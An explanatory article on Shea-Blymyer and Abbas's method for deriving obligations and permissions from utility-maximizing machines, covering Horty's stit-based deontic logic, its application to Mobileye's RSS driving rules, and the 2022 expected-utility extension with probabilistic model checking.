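# Shea-Blymyer and Abbas on Deriving Obligations from Utility-Maximizing Systems

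## What does it mean to derive an obligation from a utility function?

Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas, of Oregon State University, have developed a method in formal logic for working out which obligations a machine has by virtue of the utility it maximizes. A utility function assigns a number to each way things might go, and a utility-maximizing machine picks its actions to get the highest number it can. Given a mathematical model of such a machine and a candidate obligation, such as keeping clear of pedestrians, a computer decides whether the machine has that obligation. The central paper, from 2022, deals with machines whose actions have chance outcomes. A separate 2021 paper about self-driving cars does not use probabilities and is based on an older logic by the philosopher John Horty. Horty's logic is the easiest place to learn most of the ideas in both papers.

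In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and somebody has to choose the rewards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas begin *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022) by arguing that this choice embeds ethical and social values in numbers that are hard to interpret. Their example is an autonomous car that has permission to put others at risk in order to reduce the risk to its own passengers. This permission could follow from the relative size of two penalties, without anyone having written it down. Drivers who don't know about it can't tell whether they are in danger near the car, and designers who don't know about it can't tell whether it is something they asked for or a side effect.

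Engineers have tried to fix this by adding ethical terms to the function that the car's controller optimizes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) object in *Algorithmic Ethics* that it is generally impossible to give a high-level reading of what a particular choice of terms entails. For example, an engineer who lowers one weight generally can't say what kind of behavior will change. Shea-Blymyer (2021) makes a similar point in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* about cars that learn norms from training data, since there is no clear way to predict how new data would change the norms. By contrast, we can derive consequences from a sentence in a logic, so the plan is to keep the utility function and extract from it sentences of the form "the car ought to ensure that...".

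### Why "ought" is not "necessarily"

Engineers already specify machines in temporal logics, which have operators for "always" and "eventually". They can express necessity and possibility in these logics, but there are no separate operators for agency and obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show why these logics are not enough for obligations by distinguishing four statements, no two of which are equivalent. "The car will change lanes" is true if a lane change lies ahead, even one caused by a slippery patch. "The car can change lanes" describes an ability that the car may never use. "The car sees to it that it changes lanes" means that the car ensures the change. "The car ought to change lanes" may be true even if the car stays in its lane.

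Suppose one writes "ought" as "necessarily" anyway, with the usual box symbol. Then the rule $\Box p \rightarrow p$ applies, meaning that whatever is necessary is true. If the car ought to stop at the stop sign, then it does stop, so a car that runs the sign had no duty to stop. The problem gets worse when one asks what the car should do after a violation, because the premise "necessarily it stops, and it doesn't stop" is a contradiction, and a contradiction implies everything. "If it ought to have stopped and didn't, it ought to brake now" is then true, but it is also true with "accelerate" in place of "brake".

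Deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, gives up that rule. It became a full branch of symbolic logic with Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). In the traditional scheme, permission and prohibition can be defined in terms of obligation. An act is permissible if omitting it is not obligatory, and forbidden if omitting it is obligatory. The standard way to give these statements truth conditions is to pick out a set of ideal worlds and count as obligatory whatever is true in all of them.

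Horty found this unsatisfactory for agents. Bartha (2002), in a review of Horty's 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, retells the decisive example. You may gamble $5 on a coin toss, double or nothing, or keep the money. The best possible world is the one where you gamble and win $10, so on the ideal-world account it ought to be that you gamble, whatever the odds. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that you are obliged to gamble. What ought to be the case therefore differs from what the agent ought to do, and the second is what matters for a machine choosing among actions whose outcomes it only partly controls.

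### Histories, actions and guarantees

Horty's replacement builds on stit logic, a logic of agency whose name abbreviates "sees to it that". Stit logic models time as a tree of *moments*, ordered by a relation $<$. If two moments precede a third, one of them precedes the other, so every moment has a single past and only the future branches. A *history* is one complete branch, and $H_m$ is the set of histories that pass through moment $m$. Whether the car will arrive on time may still be open at $m$, so a statement is true or false at a pair $m/h$, a moment and a history through it. The set $|A|_m$ contains the histories through $m$ on which $A$ is true.

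An *action* is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has made a given choice. The actions open to agent $\alpha$ at $m$ form the set $Choice^m_\alpha$, which partitions $H_m$. A choice usually leaves more than one history possible.

In an invented example, a car is closing in on a slow truck. It can brake, which leaves histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ open, or change lanes, which leaves $h_3$ and $h_4$ open. On $h_3$, a driver in the next lane leaves little room and the car is delayed. On $h_4$, the lane is clear and the car arrives on time.

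The operator *cstit*, which takes its name from the logician Brian Chellas, expresses agency:

$$m/h \models [\alpha\ cstit: A] \quad \text{iff} \quad Choice^m_\alpha(h) \subseteq |A|_m$$

Here $Choice^m_\alpha(h)$ is the action to which $h$ belongs. The agent sees to it that $A$ if $A$ is true on every history its action leaves open, in which case the action *guarantees* $A$. On $h_4$ the car will be punctual, but it doesn't see to it that it is punctual, because the same lane change might have led to $h_3$. The car can ensure $A$ if at least one of its actions guarantees $A$.

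Under this operator, every agent sees to anything that is true on every history through $m$, such as the sun coming up. A stricter variant, the deliberative *dstit*, also requires $A$ to be false on some history through $m$.

### From values to "ought"

Now the utility comes in. Each history $h$ gets a number, $Value(h)$. Horty first compares sets of histories:

$$Z \leq Y \quad \text{iff} \quad Value(h) \leq Value(h') \ \text{for all } h \in Z,\ h' \in Y$$

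This is demanding, since the worst history in $Y$ has to be at least as good as the best in $Z$. To compare actions, Horty then holds fixed what everyone else does. Let $State^m_\alpha$ contain the combined choices open to the other agents. Then

$$K \preceq K' \quad \text{iff} \quad K \cap S \leq K' \cap S \ \text{for every } S \in State^m_\alpha$$

and $K'$ strictly dominates $K$, written $K \prec K'$, if this holds in one direction only. Lecture notes from the Ruhr University Bochum, *Session 10* (2019), show why the case-by-case step is there. A student can study or slack, and an administrator picks a strict or a lenient examiner. Slacking under the lenient examiner may turn out better than studying under the strict one, so the two actions taken whole don't compare. Under either examiner, though, studying beats slacking, and that is reason enough to study.

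The optimal actions are those that no other action strictly dominates, and the obligations are what all of them guarantee:

$$Optimal^m_\alpha = \{K \in Choice^m_\alpha \mid \text{there is no } K' \in Choice^m_\alpha \text{ with } K \prec K'\}$$

$$m/h \models \odot[\alpha\ cstit: A] \quad \text{iff} \quad K \subseteq |A|_m \ \text{for all } K \in Optimal^m_\alpha$$

This is the "ought" of Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU). Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, points out that Horty's official definition is more complicated and that this simpler version is a theorem for finite settings. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume finitely many choices at each moment, so they can use the simpler version as the definition.

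In the truck example, suppose that braking leads to histories worth 4 or 6, changing lanes leads to histories worth 3 or 10, and there are no other agents. Neither action dominates the other, because changing lanes has both the worst possible outcome, 3, and the best, 10. Both actions are therefore optimal, and the car ought to ensure only what both guarantee, so it has no obligation to brake or to change lanes. Under the ideal-world account, the car would be obligated to change lanes because that could lead to the history worth 10, which repeats the gambling mistake.

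With only these two actions, the result is nearly empty. Together they cover every history through $m$, so anything they both guarantee is true whatever the car does. For an obligation to have content, there must be an action that isn't optimal. Suppose the car can also keep its speed, which leads to two histories, worth 1 and 2, and it hits the truck in both. Each of the other actions strictly dominates this one. "The car doesn't hit the truck" is then true in every history of the two optimal actions and false in the rest, so the car ought to see to it, and can do so by taking either optimal action.

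Letting the neighboring driver's choice decide which history comes about does not change the result. Whether 4 is paired with 3 or with 10, braking is better under one of the neighbor's choices and changing lanes is better under the other. The ordering is also cautious in the version without other agents. If the bad outcome of the lane change rises from 3 to 5, there is still no obligation to change lanes, because braking might yield 6. The lane change dominates only when its bad outcome reaches 6. The likelihood of each outcome does not affect the ordering, so the result is the same whether the 10 is nearly certain or very unlikely. Bartha notes that Horty's framework cannot represent probabilities, and the 2022 logic departs from it here by ranking actions by expected utility.

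Permission is the dual of obligation, so $\alpha$ has permission to ensure $A$ unless $\alpha$ ought to ensure $\neg A$. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain this as the agent being able to ensure $A$ without violating any obligation. Their formula is weaker, since it requires only that some optimal action leave open a history on which $A$ is true. Under the formula, the car in the opening example has its worrying permission if one of its optimal actions might endanger somebody, even if no action makes the danger certain.

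When a car has finitely many choices, some action is always optimal, and if the car ought to ensure $A$, that action guarantees $A$. So the car can meet an obligation at the moment when it holds. This makes obligation stronger than Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's informal remarks suggest. They say that a car might fail to meet an obligation because it can't change lanes.

The definition has a stranger consequence for the agent's own future choices. Nair discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, in which a man is invited to a former girlfriend's wedding. If he accepts, he can later behave well (worth 10) or badly (worth −5); if he declines, the outcome is worth 2 whatever he does. As with the truck, neither accepting nor declining dominates, so he doesn't even have an obligation to avoid accepting and then misbehaving, although this is entirely up to him. The definition treats his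 later conduct as if it were outside his control. Horty's remedy is to evaluate whole strategies, meaning coherent sequences of choices. The same issue plainly arises for a machine that acts many times a second.

### Putting a machine into the logic

The 2022 paper describes the machine as a *Markov decision process* (MDP) rather than as a tree of histories, which engineers don't usually use. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and the rewards for entering states. A *policy* specifies the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes expected accumulated reward.

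Running an MDP forward from a starting state produces a tree of possible runs. Each run is a history, an action is the set of runs that begin with it, and a run's value can be the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The 2021 paper does something similar with a transition system that has weights but no probabilities.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use *Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic* (PCTL) to describe what happens along these runs when chance is involved. PCTL adds probability bounds to temporal statements, so $P_{\geq 0.6}[\text{eventually } goal]$ means that the chance of ever reaching the goal is at least 60 percent. If no policy is fixed, such a lower bound has to hold under every policy the agent could follow.

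*Model checking* is an automatic procedure that decides whether a model satisfies a formula. Unlike a test drive, it covers everything the model allows, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate. To check an obligation, the procedure finds the optimal first actions and then checks whether each of them guarantees the statement in question.

A positive answer means that the machine has the obligation, not that it meets it. The definitions separate the two because the truth of $\odot[\alpha\ cstit: A]$ depends only on the moment, while what the car does depends on the history. If the car keeps its speed and hits the truck, then on that history it is true both that it ought to have ensured no collision and that it collided, without the kind of contradiction that ruled out the box. A machine that always takes an optimal action meets all the obligations it has at that moment, because of how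 the logic defines them. Violations come from machines that fall short of maximizing, for example because training stopped too early or the brakes failed.

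## What did the method show about self-driving cars?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first applied Horty's logic to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars proposed by Mobileye, then a division of Intel. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), they wrote some of the rules as formulas and derived an unwelcome consequence. Their longer 2021 paper, *Algorithmic Ethics*, revises the formulas and adds software, which they ran on a controller for highway driving.

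Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduce RSS by pointing out that a car in the middle of a busy highway can't stop its neighbors from hitting it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, and they turn the legal duty of care into five rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right-of-way is given, not taken.
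4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

There are equations behind the rules. A car at speed $v_r$ that follows a car at speed $v_f$ has to keep a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

This gap covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes at rate $b_{\max}$ while the rear car accelerates at rate $a$ for its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at rate $b_{\min}$. For example, if both cars travel at 20 meters per second, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s², the gap is about 40 meters. The guarantee no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$.

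Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds as RSS prescribes, none will collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of the part about motion along the lane. The engineering body IEEE used RSS as the starting point for a standard on automated driving, as Tom's Hardware reported in *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active, with a 2025 amendment. Beyond what the proofs establish about cars that follow the rules, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wanted to know what else the rules require or allow.

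### From driving rules to formulas

Let $\varphi$ mean "collision with the car ahead". The obvious formula for the rear-end rule is

$$\odot[\alpha\ cstit: \neg\varphi]$$

so that car $\alpha$ ought to ensure that there is no such collision. The alternative uses the deliberative *dstit*, under which an agent sees to something only if it could have turned out otherwise:

$$\odot[\alpha\ cstit: \neg[\alpha\ dstit: \varphi]]$$

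Under this formula the car ought to *refrain* from causing the collision.

The two obligations differ when a crash is unavoidable. No action then guarantees $\neg\varphi$, so the car is no longer obligated to ensure that there is no collision. It is still obligated to refrain from deliberately bringing one about, and it meets this obligation whatever it does, because an agent can't deliberately bring about something that was going to happen anyway. In 2020 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas preferred the obligation to refrain because they mistakenly thought the plain obligation would remain in force when the car couldn't meet it. In 2021 they counted its lapsing as an advantage. They still saw a use for the obligation to refrain, since it may take less computation than having the car work out which obligations have lapsed.

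Hardly any single action can guarantee a whole trip without a collision, so the car will rarely have the plain obligation to avoid one. The car counts as refraining as long as its action leaves open at least one history without a crash, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the rest to a faster, lower-level controller. This requirement is very weak, because a car could take an action that leads to a crash on all but one history, reach a point where the crash is inevitable, and crash without ever having failed to refrain.

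The right-of-way rule caused more trouble. In the first version, $\alpha$ ought to ensure that it doesn't drive through the conflict region unless every other car yields, which means ensuring that either $\alpha$ stays out or everyone else yields. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that if an agent ought to ensure "$A$ or $B$", and $A$ is false on every history, then it ought to ensure $B$. Suppose $\alpha$ is sliding into a junction on a wet road and can't stay out. The rule then implies that $\alpha$ ought to make everyone else yield, which is unreasonable.

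They replace this version with

$$\odot[\alpha\ cstit: \Box(\neg g_\alpha \rightarrow \neg p_\alpha)]$$

where $\Box$ means "always", $g_\alpha$ means that $\alpha$ has the right-of-way and $p_\alpha$ means that it drives through. They describe this as a more passive attitude, since a car without the right-of-way simply doesn't go. But "if not $g_\alpha$, then not $p_\alpha$" is equivalent to "$g_\alpha$ or not $p_\alpha$", so the same theorem applies, and the sliding car now ought to ensure that it has the right-of-way. I.e., the repair doesn't work. Because an agent in this logic never has an obligation that it can't meet, a sliding car that can't make the others yield has neither version of the obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also add an obligation for all the cars as a group to give somebody the right-of-way, since otherwise traffic would come to a standstill.

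Finally, RSS is meant to allow some assertiveness. A car that waits for a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust would block traffic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat this as a sixth rule. In 2020 they made it an obligation, so that a car sometimes had to force its way in. In 2021 they made it a permission:

$$P([\alpha\ cstit: \neg[\alpha\ dstit: \chi]]\,/\,w_\alpha)$$

$\chi$ means that $\alpha$ waits until it has the right-of-way, and the part after the slash restricts the comparison to histories on which $\alpha$ wants to change lanes. The car may refrain from deliberately waiting, but it may also wait if waiting yields higher rewards.

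This permission can conflict with the right-of-way rule. Suppose every optimal action guarantees that the car waits its turn, which is roughly what the right-of-way obligation means, and that the car could have gone out of turn instead. Then every optimal action deliberately ensures waiting, so the car doesn't have the permission.

### Accidents between other cars

The main finding concerns accidents in which the self-driving car isn't hit. RSS has a car calculate its response to each other car separately, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take to mean that RSS doesn't cover accidents between two other cars. They object that a driver can be at fault for helping to cause one. For example, a driver who brakes repeatedly may make the car behind do the same, until a third car runs into that car.

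Let $\varphi$ now mean an accident between two other cars that $\alpha$ is able to facilitate. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write "$\alpha$ facilitates the accident" as $[\alpha\ dstit: \varphi]$, and "$\alpha$ refrains from facilitating it" as $[\alpha\ dstit: \neg[\alpha\ dstit: \varphi]]$. On their reading, RSS lets the car refrain from refraining. But Horty's book has a theorem that refraining from refraining is the same as doing:

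$$[\alpha\ dstit: \neg[\alpha\ dstit: \neg[\alpha\ dstit: \varphi]]] \equiv [\alpha\ dstit: \varphi]$$

When an agent can choose between actions that guarantee the accident and actions that don't, it refrains by taking one that doesn't, so it can refrain from refraining only by taking one that does. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS in effect allows cars to facilitate accidents between others, and that it needs refinement.

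The theorem is correct, but it's less clear that the formula captures RSS. The two remarks Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are about computation. The car computes one constraint for each neighbor and obeys them all together, and the definitions ensure that the constraints never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't say in either remark that accidents between others don't matter, and their stated aim for RSS is a car that is never part of the cause of an accident.

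Still, none of the detailed definitions rules out the repeated braking. A front car may brake at any rate up to $b_{\max}$, with or without a reason. The fifth rule, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set aside as too vague, also has a mathematical definition, but it only requires the car to take evasive action against a danger to itself while responding properly to everyone else. Under the logic's definition of permission, whatever the rules don't forbid is permitted, which makes Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's reading more natural than the two remarks alone would.

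A bigger problem is that $[\alpha\ dstit: \varphi]$ is too strong for "facilitates". It requires the accident to happen on every history that $\alpha$'s action leaves open, whatever the other drivers do. Repeated braking doesn't guarantee a pile-up, since the last driver could have kept a safe distance. By the RSS proof, an accident on such a road means somebody failed to respond properly. The formula is therefore false in the case that motivated it. To express facilitation, one would want to say the braking made the accident more likely, but this logic has no probabilities. I think the gap in RSS is real, but you can find it by reading the definitions, and the theorem adds little.

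### What happens to an obligation at the next moment

A car makes a long series of choices, so it matters whether its obligations survive from one to the next. Writing $X$ for "at the next moment", one might expect that

$$\odot[\alpha\ cstit: X\varphi] \rightarrow X\odot[\alpha\ cstit: \varphi]$$

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that a car's obligation now to ensure that $\varphi$ is true next doesn't imply that, at the next moment, it ought to ensure $\varphi$. In an example from their 2020 paper, a car behind a slower one ought to stay in its lane because passing risks a head-on collision, but it pulls out anyway. At the next moment it is in the opposite lane on every history, so it can't then have an obligation to be in its own. Instead, it ought to get back within two time steps. This obligation follows from the values of the remaining histories, so a designer doesn't have to write it down.

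The pattern becomes valid if we add that the car acts optimally, written $a^*$:

$$\odot[\alpha\ cstit: X\varphi] \wedge a^* \rightarrow X\odot[\alpha\ cstit: \varphi]$$

Every optimal action guarantees $X\varphi$, so once the car has taken one, $\varphi$ is true on all the remaining histories. The car then "ought" to ensure $\varphi$ only in a trivial sense, because $\varphi$ is true whatever it does.

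The cases where the agent has failed are more interesting. If someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and doesn't go today, they ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas derive a pattern like this only for models in which, after such a failure, all the optimal actions at the next moment guarantee the visit, which comes close to assuming the result.

### The model checker

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe the car as a *stit automaton* so that a computer can check its obligations. This is a graph of states in which an action may lead to several next states, and every transition has a weight. An accumulation function turns the weights along a run into the value of that history. It could be a discounted sum, a long-run average or the lowest weight. If the weights are times to collision, the lowest weight measures how close the car came to a collision.

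For each possible first action, the program builds a version of the automaton that must begin with that action, and computes the best and worst values of its runs. It discards an action if its best value is below another action's worst value. In the truck example from the previous section, the values range from 4 to 6 for braking, 3 to 10 for changing lanes and 1 to 2 for keeping speed. The program discards keeping speed because its best value, 2, is below braking's worst value, 4. The other two intervals are *undominated*. The program then uses an existing model checker, nuXmv, to check whether every run that starts with a remaining action satisfies the formula. If any run violates it, the car doesn't have the obligation. The time this check takes is proportional to the size of the automaton but exponential in the length of the formula.

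Each interval covers all the runs of an action, so the program doesn't compare actions separately for each thing other agents might do, as Horty does. In the earlier student example, studying is better than slacking under either examiner, but the intervals for the two may overlap, and the program would then keep both. With other drivers in the model, it can therefore keep too many actions and miss obligations that the definition implies.

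### The highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested their method on a published controller that lets a car merge onto a highway, cruise and exit. If every car uses it, no cars collide, and each car either completes its maneuver or safely abandons it. They modeled the controller as a small automaton and made a collision reachable from almost every state, because a car without the controller might drive recklessly.

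Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first checked three abilities, and the car had all of them: it can get onto the highway, it can reach the exit lane within four steps, and it has at least one future without a collision. The obligation never to collide did not hold in any state except the one where the car has given up on entering, because in the other states no action by the car guarantees safety. Even the obligation never to collide *given that no collision ever happens* did not hold, although it sounds like a tautology. The condition changes which histories the program compares, but it doesn't give the car control over other drivers. They conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the cars as a group.

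They then modified the automaton. The car could now choose not to yield at the highway entry, and a collision happened only if it did so while a second car drove aggressively. They also tried a second set of weights. The results at the entry were:

| | Original | Modified | Modified, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought to avoid a collision at the next step | No | Yes | No |
| May refrain from deliberately waiting for right-of-way ("assertive") | Yes, trivially | No | Yes |
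| May deliberately not wait ("aggressive") | No | No | Yes |

In the original version, the assertive permission holds whatever the weights are, because the car waits on every run from that state and so never waits deliberately. In the modified version, the first set of weights makes yielding the only optimal action, which gives the car the obligation to avoid a collision and removes both permissions. The second set makes not yielding optimal, which reverses these results.

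Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also imagined the car as an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. The original controller has permission to reach the exit within four steps. In the modified version, weights that favor courteous cruising can remove that permission, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call an ethically difficult position.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose the weights by hand to bring out these effects, so the study isn't evidence about the obligations of any car on the road. It does show that the program can link a change in weights to a change in obligations. The study was less successful at separating assertive from aggressive driving, because the car had either both permissions or neither, apart from the trivial case.

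## How does the 2022 paper derive obligations under uncertainty, and are they real obligations?

In Horty's logic, the highway car almost never had an obligation to avoid collisions, because an unlikely mistake by another driver counts as much as a likely one. In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), which ranks actions by expected utility. EAU also allows the content of an obligation to be a statement about a probability.

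EAU formulas follow this grammar:

$$A := \phi \mid \neg A \mid A \wedge A \mid [\alpha\ cstit: A] \mid \otimes[\alpha\ cstit: A]$$

Here $\phi$ is a PCTL formula, which describes outcomes and their chances, and $\otimes$ is the new "ought". A nurse robot whose wheels sometimes slip can't guarantee that it will never speed, but it may be able to guarantee some chance of never speeding. The formula

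$$\otimes[\alpha\ cstit: P_{\geq 0.1}[\text{always } \neg speed]]$$

means that the robot ought to ensure at least a 10 percent chance that it never speeds. Such thresholds can look arbitrary, as Makarova and Abbas (2025) concede in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, but engineers often get them from the failure rates of components and from a wider case for what is acceptable.

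Under Horty's logic, the car in the truck example had no obligation to brake (worth 4 or 6) or to change lanes (worth 3 or 10). If both outcomes of each action are equally likely, braking has an expected utility of 5 and changing lanes has 6.5. Changing lanes is then the only optimal action, so the car ought to ensure everything that changing lanes guarantees. The car still ought not to hit the truck, and it also ought to change lanes. In a one-step choice like this, where every outcome has some chance, a dominated action has a lower expected utility than the action that dominates it, so the car keeps its old obligations when it gains new ones.

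The new obligations are more sensitive to the exact utilities and probabilities. Horty's ordering depends only on which histories are better than which, so raising the 10 to 1,000 would not change the obligation. In EAU, lowering the 10 to 6.5 reduces the lane change's expected utility to 4.75, so the car ought to brake instead. With the original values, the lane change has the higher expected utility only if the chance of a clear lane is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. EAU accounts for other drivers only through these probabilities, since an MDP has a single agent and EAU drops Horty's case-by-case comparison of what everyone else might do.

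### Scoring an action

Most choices lead to further choices, so EAU scores an action recursively. Let $M'_K$ be the set of moments that can come next after action $K$. The quality of $K$ is

$$Q(K) = \sum_{m' \in M'_K} Pr_\alpha(m' \mid m) \max_{K' \in Choice^{m'}_\alpha} Q(K')$$

I.e., one takes the best action at each possible next moment and averages their qualities, weighted by the chance of getting there. Where later choices no longer affect the utility, $Q(K)$ is simply the sum of $Value(h) \cdot Pr_\alpha(h \mid m)$ over the histories in $K$. The optimal actions are those with the highest quality, and the definition of "ought" has the same shape as Horty's:

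$$E\text{-}Optimal^m_\alpha = \{K \in Choice^m_\alpha \mid \text{there is no } K' \in Choice^m_\alpha \text{ with } Q(K) < Q(K')\}$$

$$m/h \models \otimes[\alpha\ cstit: A] \quad \text{iff} \quad K \subseteq |A|_m \ \text{for all } K \in E\text{-}Optimal^m_\alpha$$

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate this with a small tree. At moment $m$, the agent can take $K_1$ or $K_2$. Taking $K_1$ leads with certainty to a second moment $m'$, where the agent chooses between $K_3$ and $K_4$.

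| History | Actions | Chance after those actions | Value | True statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $K_1$, then $K_3$ | 1.0 | 7 | $A$ |
| $h_2$ | $K_1$, then $K_4$ | 0.7 | 8 | $B$, $H$ |
| $h_3$ | $K_1$, then $K_4$ | 0.3 | 4 | $B$, $T$ |
| $h_4$ | $K_2$ | 0.5 | 10 | $B$, $H$ |
| $h_5$ | $K_2$ | 0.5 | 5 | $B$, $T$ |

The letters have no official meaning, but they fit a gamble, with $B$ for betting, $A$ for abstaining, and $H$ and $T$ for heads and tails. The calculation starts at the end of the tree:

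- $Q(K_3) = 7.0$
- $Q(K_4) = 0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 4 = 6.8$
- $Q(K_1) = 1.0 \times \max(7.0, 6.8) = 7.0$
- $Q(K_2) = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5$

$K_2$ is the only optimal action at $m$. $B$ is true on both histories of $K_2$, so the agent ought to ensure $B$. It has no obligation to ensure $H$, which is false on $h_5$. If the agent takes $K_1$ anyway, the best action at $m'$ is $K_3$, so it then ought to ensure $A$ and no longer has an obligation to ensure $B$. Under Horty's ordering, none of these actions dominates another, and the agent would have no obligation about $A$ or $B$ at either moment.

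The obligation to ensure $B$ depends on $K_2$ being worth half a point more than $K_1$. If $h_5$ were worth 4 instead of 5, the two actions would tie at 7.0. Both would then be optimal, and the obligation would disappear because $K_1$ allows $h_1$. But the formula for the obligation is the same however large the margin is.

The recursion also scores each action on the assumption that the agent will choose well later. In Zimmerman's wedding case, accepting the invitation has a quality of 10, assuming the man then behaves well, and declining has a quality of 2. He therefore ought to accept, whereas Horty's simple definition didn't settle whether he should. But he doesn't yet have an obligation to accept and behave well, because obligations depend on what an action guarantees, and he could still misbehave after accepting. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later addressed this mismatch between scores and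 guarantees with strategic obligations, which concern what an optimal policy ensures if the agent follows it throughout.

### Bellman optimality and the model checker

Reinforcement learning already has a standard account of the best action, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In an MDP with rewards $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, the quality of action $a$ in state $s$ is

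$$Q(a) = \sum_{s'} Pr(s' \mid s, a)\left(R(s') + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q(a')\right)$$

and the Bellman-optimal action is the one with the highest $Q(a)$. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas connect the two accounts by taking the value of a history to be the discounted sum of its rewards. All histories through a moment share the same past, so the rewards already collected add the same amount to every action and can't affect the ranking. What remains is the reward for entering the next state plus the discounted value of acting optimally from there, which is Bellman's formula. The two accounts therefore pick out the same actions.

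This result holds when history values are discounted sums. It doesn't cover the other ways of valuing a run that the 2021 program allowed, such as taking the lowest weight along it.

The equivalence lets the model checker use standard tools:

1. Value iteration, which updates an estimate of each state's value until the estimates settle, finds the optimal first actions.
2. For each of these actions, the program builds a model in which it is the only possible first action.
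3. PRISM, an existing model checker for probabilistic systems, decides whether the PCTL formula is true in each of these models. If it is false in any of them, the agent doesn't have the obligation.

The second step also fills a gap in the written definition. A PCTL formula is true or false of a state, not of a single history. In the example, "$H$ has at least a 50 percent chance" is false at $m$, because the agent could take $K_1$ and then $K_3$, which rules $H$ out. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas nevertheless say that $K_2$ ensures this statement, since $H$ has a 50 percent chance once the agent has taken $K_2$. That result requires evaluating the formula in the part of the tree that remains after the action, as the program does.

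Since the program fixes only the first action, a lower bound on a probability has to hold under every policy the agent could follow afterward. In one of the paper's examples, a nurse robot ought to ensure, with probability 1, that it eventually helps a patient. The robot has this obligation only if no later choice could stop it from helping. If it could sit idle forever, the obligation fails, even if an optimal robot would never do so. Denying an upper bound takes only one policy that exceeds it. After $K_1$, $\neg P_{\leq 0.6}[H]$ is true because the policy with $K_4$ gives $H$ a 70 percent chance. An obligation of this form requires only that such a policy remain available.

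### Which laws does the new "ought" obey?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas list seven principles and prove them in an appendix. Four follow almost immediately, because obligation is defined as one set being contained in another. If two statements are equivalent, either both are obligatory or neither is. Anything that is always true is obligatory, in the same trivial sense as in Horty's logic. An obligation to ensure "$A$ and $B$" implies separate obligations to ensure $A$ and to ensure $B$, and those two together imply the original obligation.

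The principle they call "ought implies can" is wrong as printed:

$$\otimes[\alpha\ cstit: A] \rightarrow [\alpha\ cstit: A]$$

The right-hand side means that the agent *does* ensure $A$, not that it can. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's own example refutes the formula. At $m$ the agent ought to ensure $B$, and this is true on every history through $m$, including $h_1$. But on $h_1$ the agent takes $K_1$, which doesn't guarantee $B$, and $B$ is false. The formula would also bring back the rule that whatever is obligatory is true, which they had rejected in 2021, because whatever an agent ensures is true.

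The appendix proof shows that *some* available action guarantees $A$, which supports a weaker formula:

$$\otimes[\alpha\ cstit: A] \rightarrow \Diamond[\alpha\ cstit: A]$$

where $\Diamond$ means "on some history through this moment". This is the usual way to write the principle in stit logic. Van Berkel and Lyon (2019) have it as an axiom in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, and so do Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*. The error does little damage. The model checker doesn't use the formula, and the proofs that rely on it need only the weaker version.

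Two proofs show that obligations never conflict. If an agent ought to ensure both $A$ and $\neg A$, any optimal action would have to contain only histories on which both are true, and there are none. Two agents can't have opposite obligations either. If they did, one would have an action that guarantees $A$ and the other an action that guarantees $\neg A$. Stit logic assumes that agents choose independently, so they could take both actions at once, and $A$ would be both true and false.

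Because obligations in Horty's logic can't conflict, the logic can't properly express a true moral dilemma or an obligation that nobody can fulfill, as Shea-Blymyer acknowledged in his 2021 survey. One of his examples is a set of rules for holiday cottages: there must be no fence, and if there is a fence, it must be white. Suppose every possible future contains a fence. Then having a fence is obligatory, because anything unavoidable is, and adding the ban on fences produces a contradiction. People would have no trouble with this case and would paint the fence white. EAU has the same problem because its definition has the same form. It also lacks Horty's operator for conditional obligations, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left for future work, so it can't directly express the rule about white fences.

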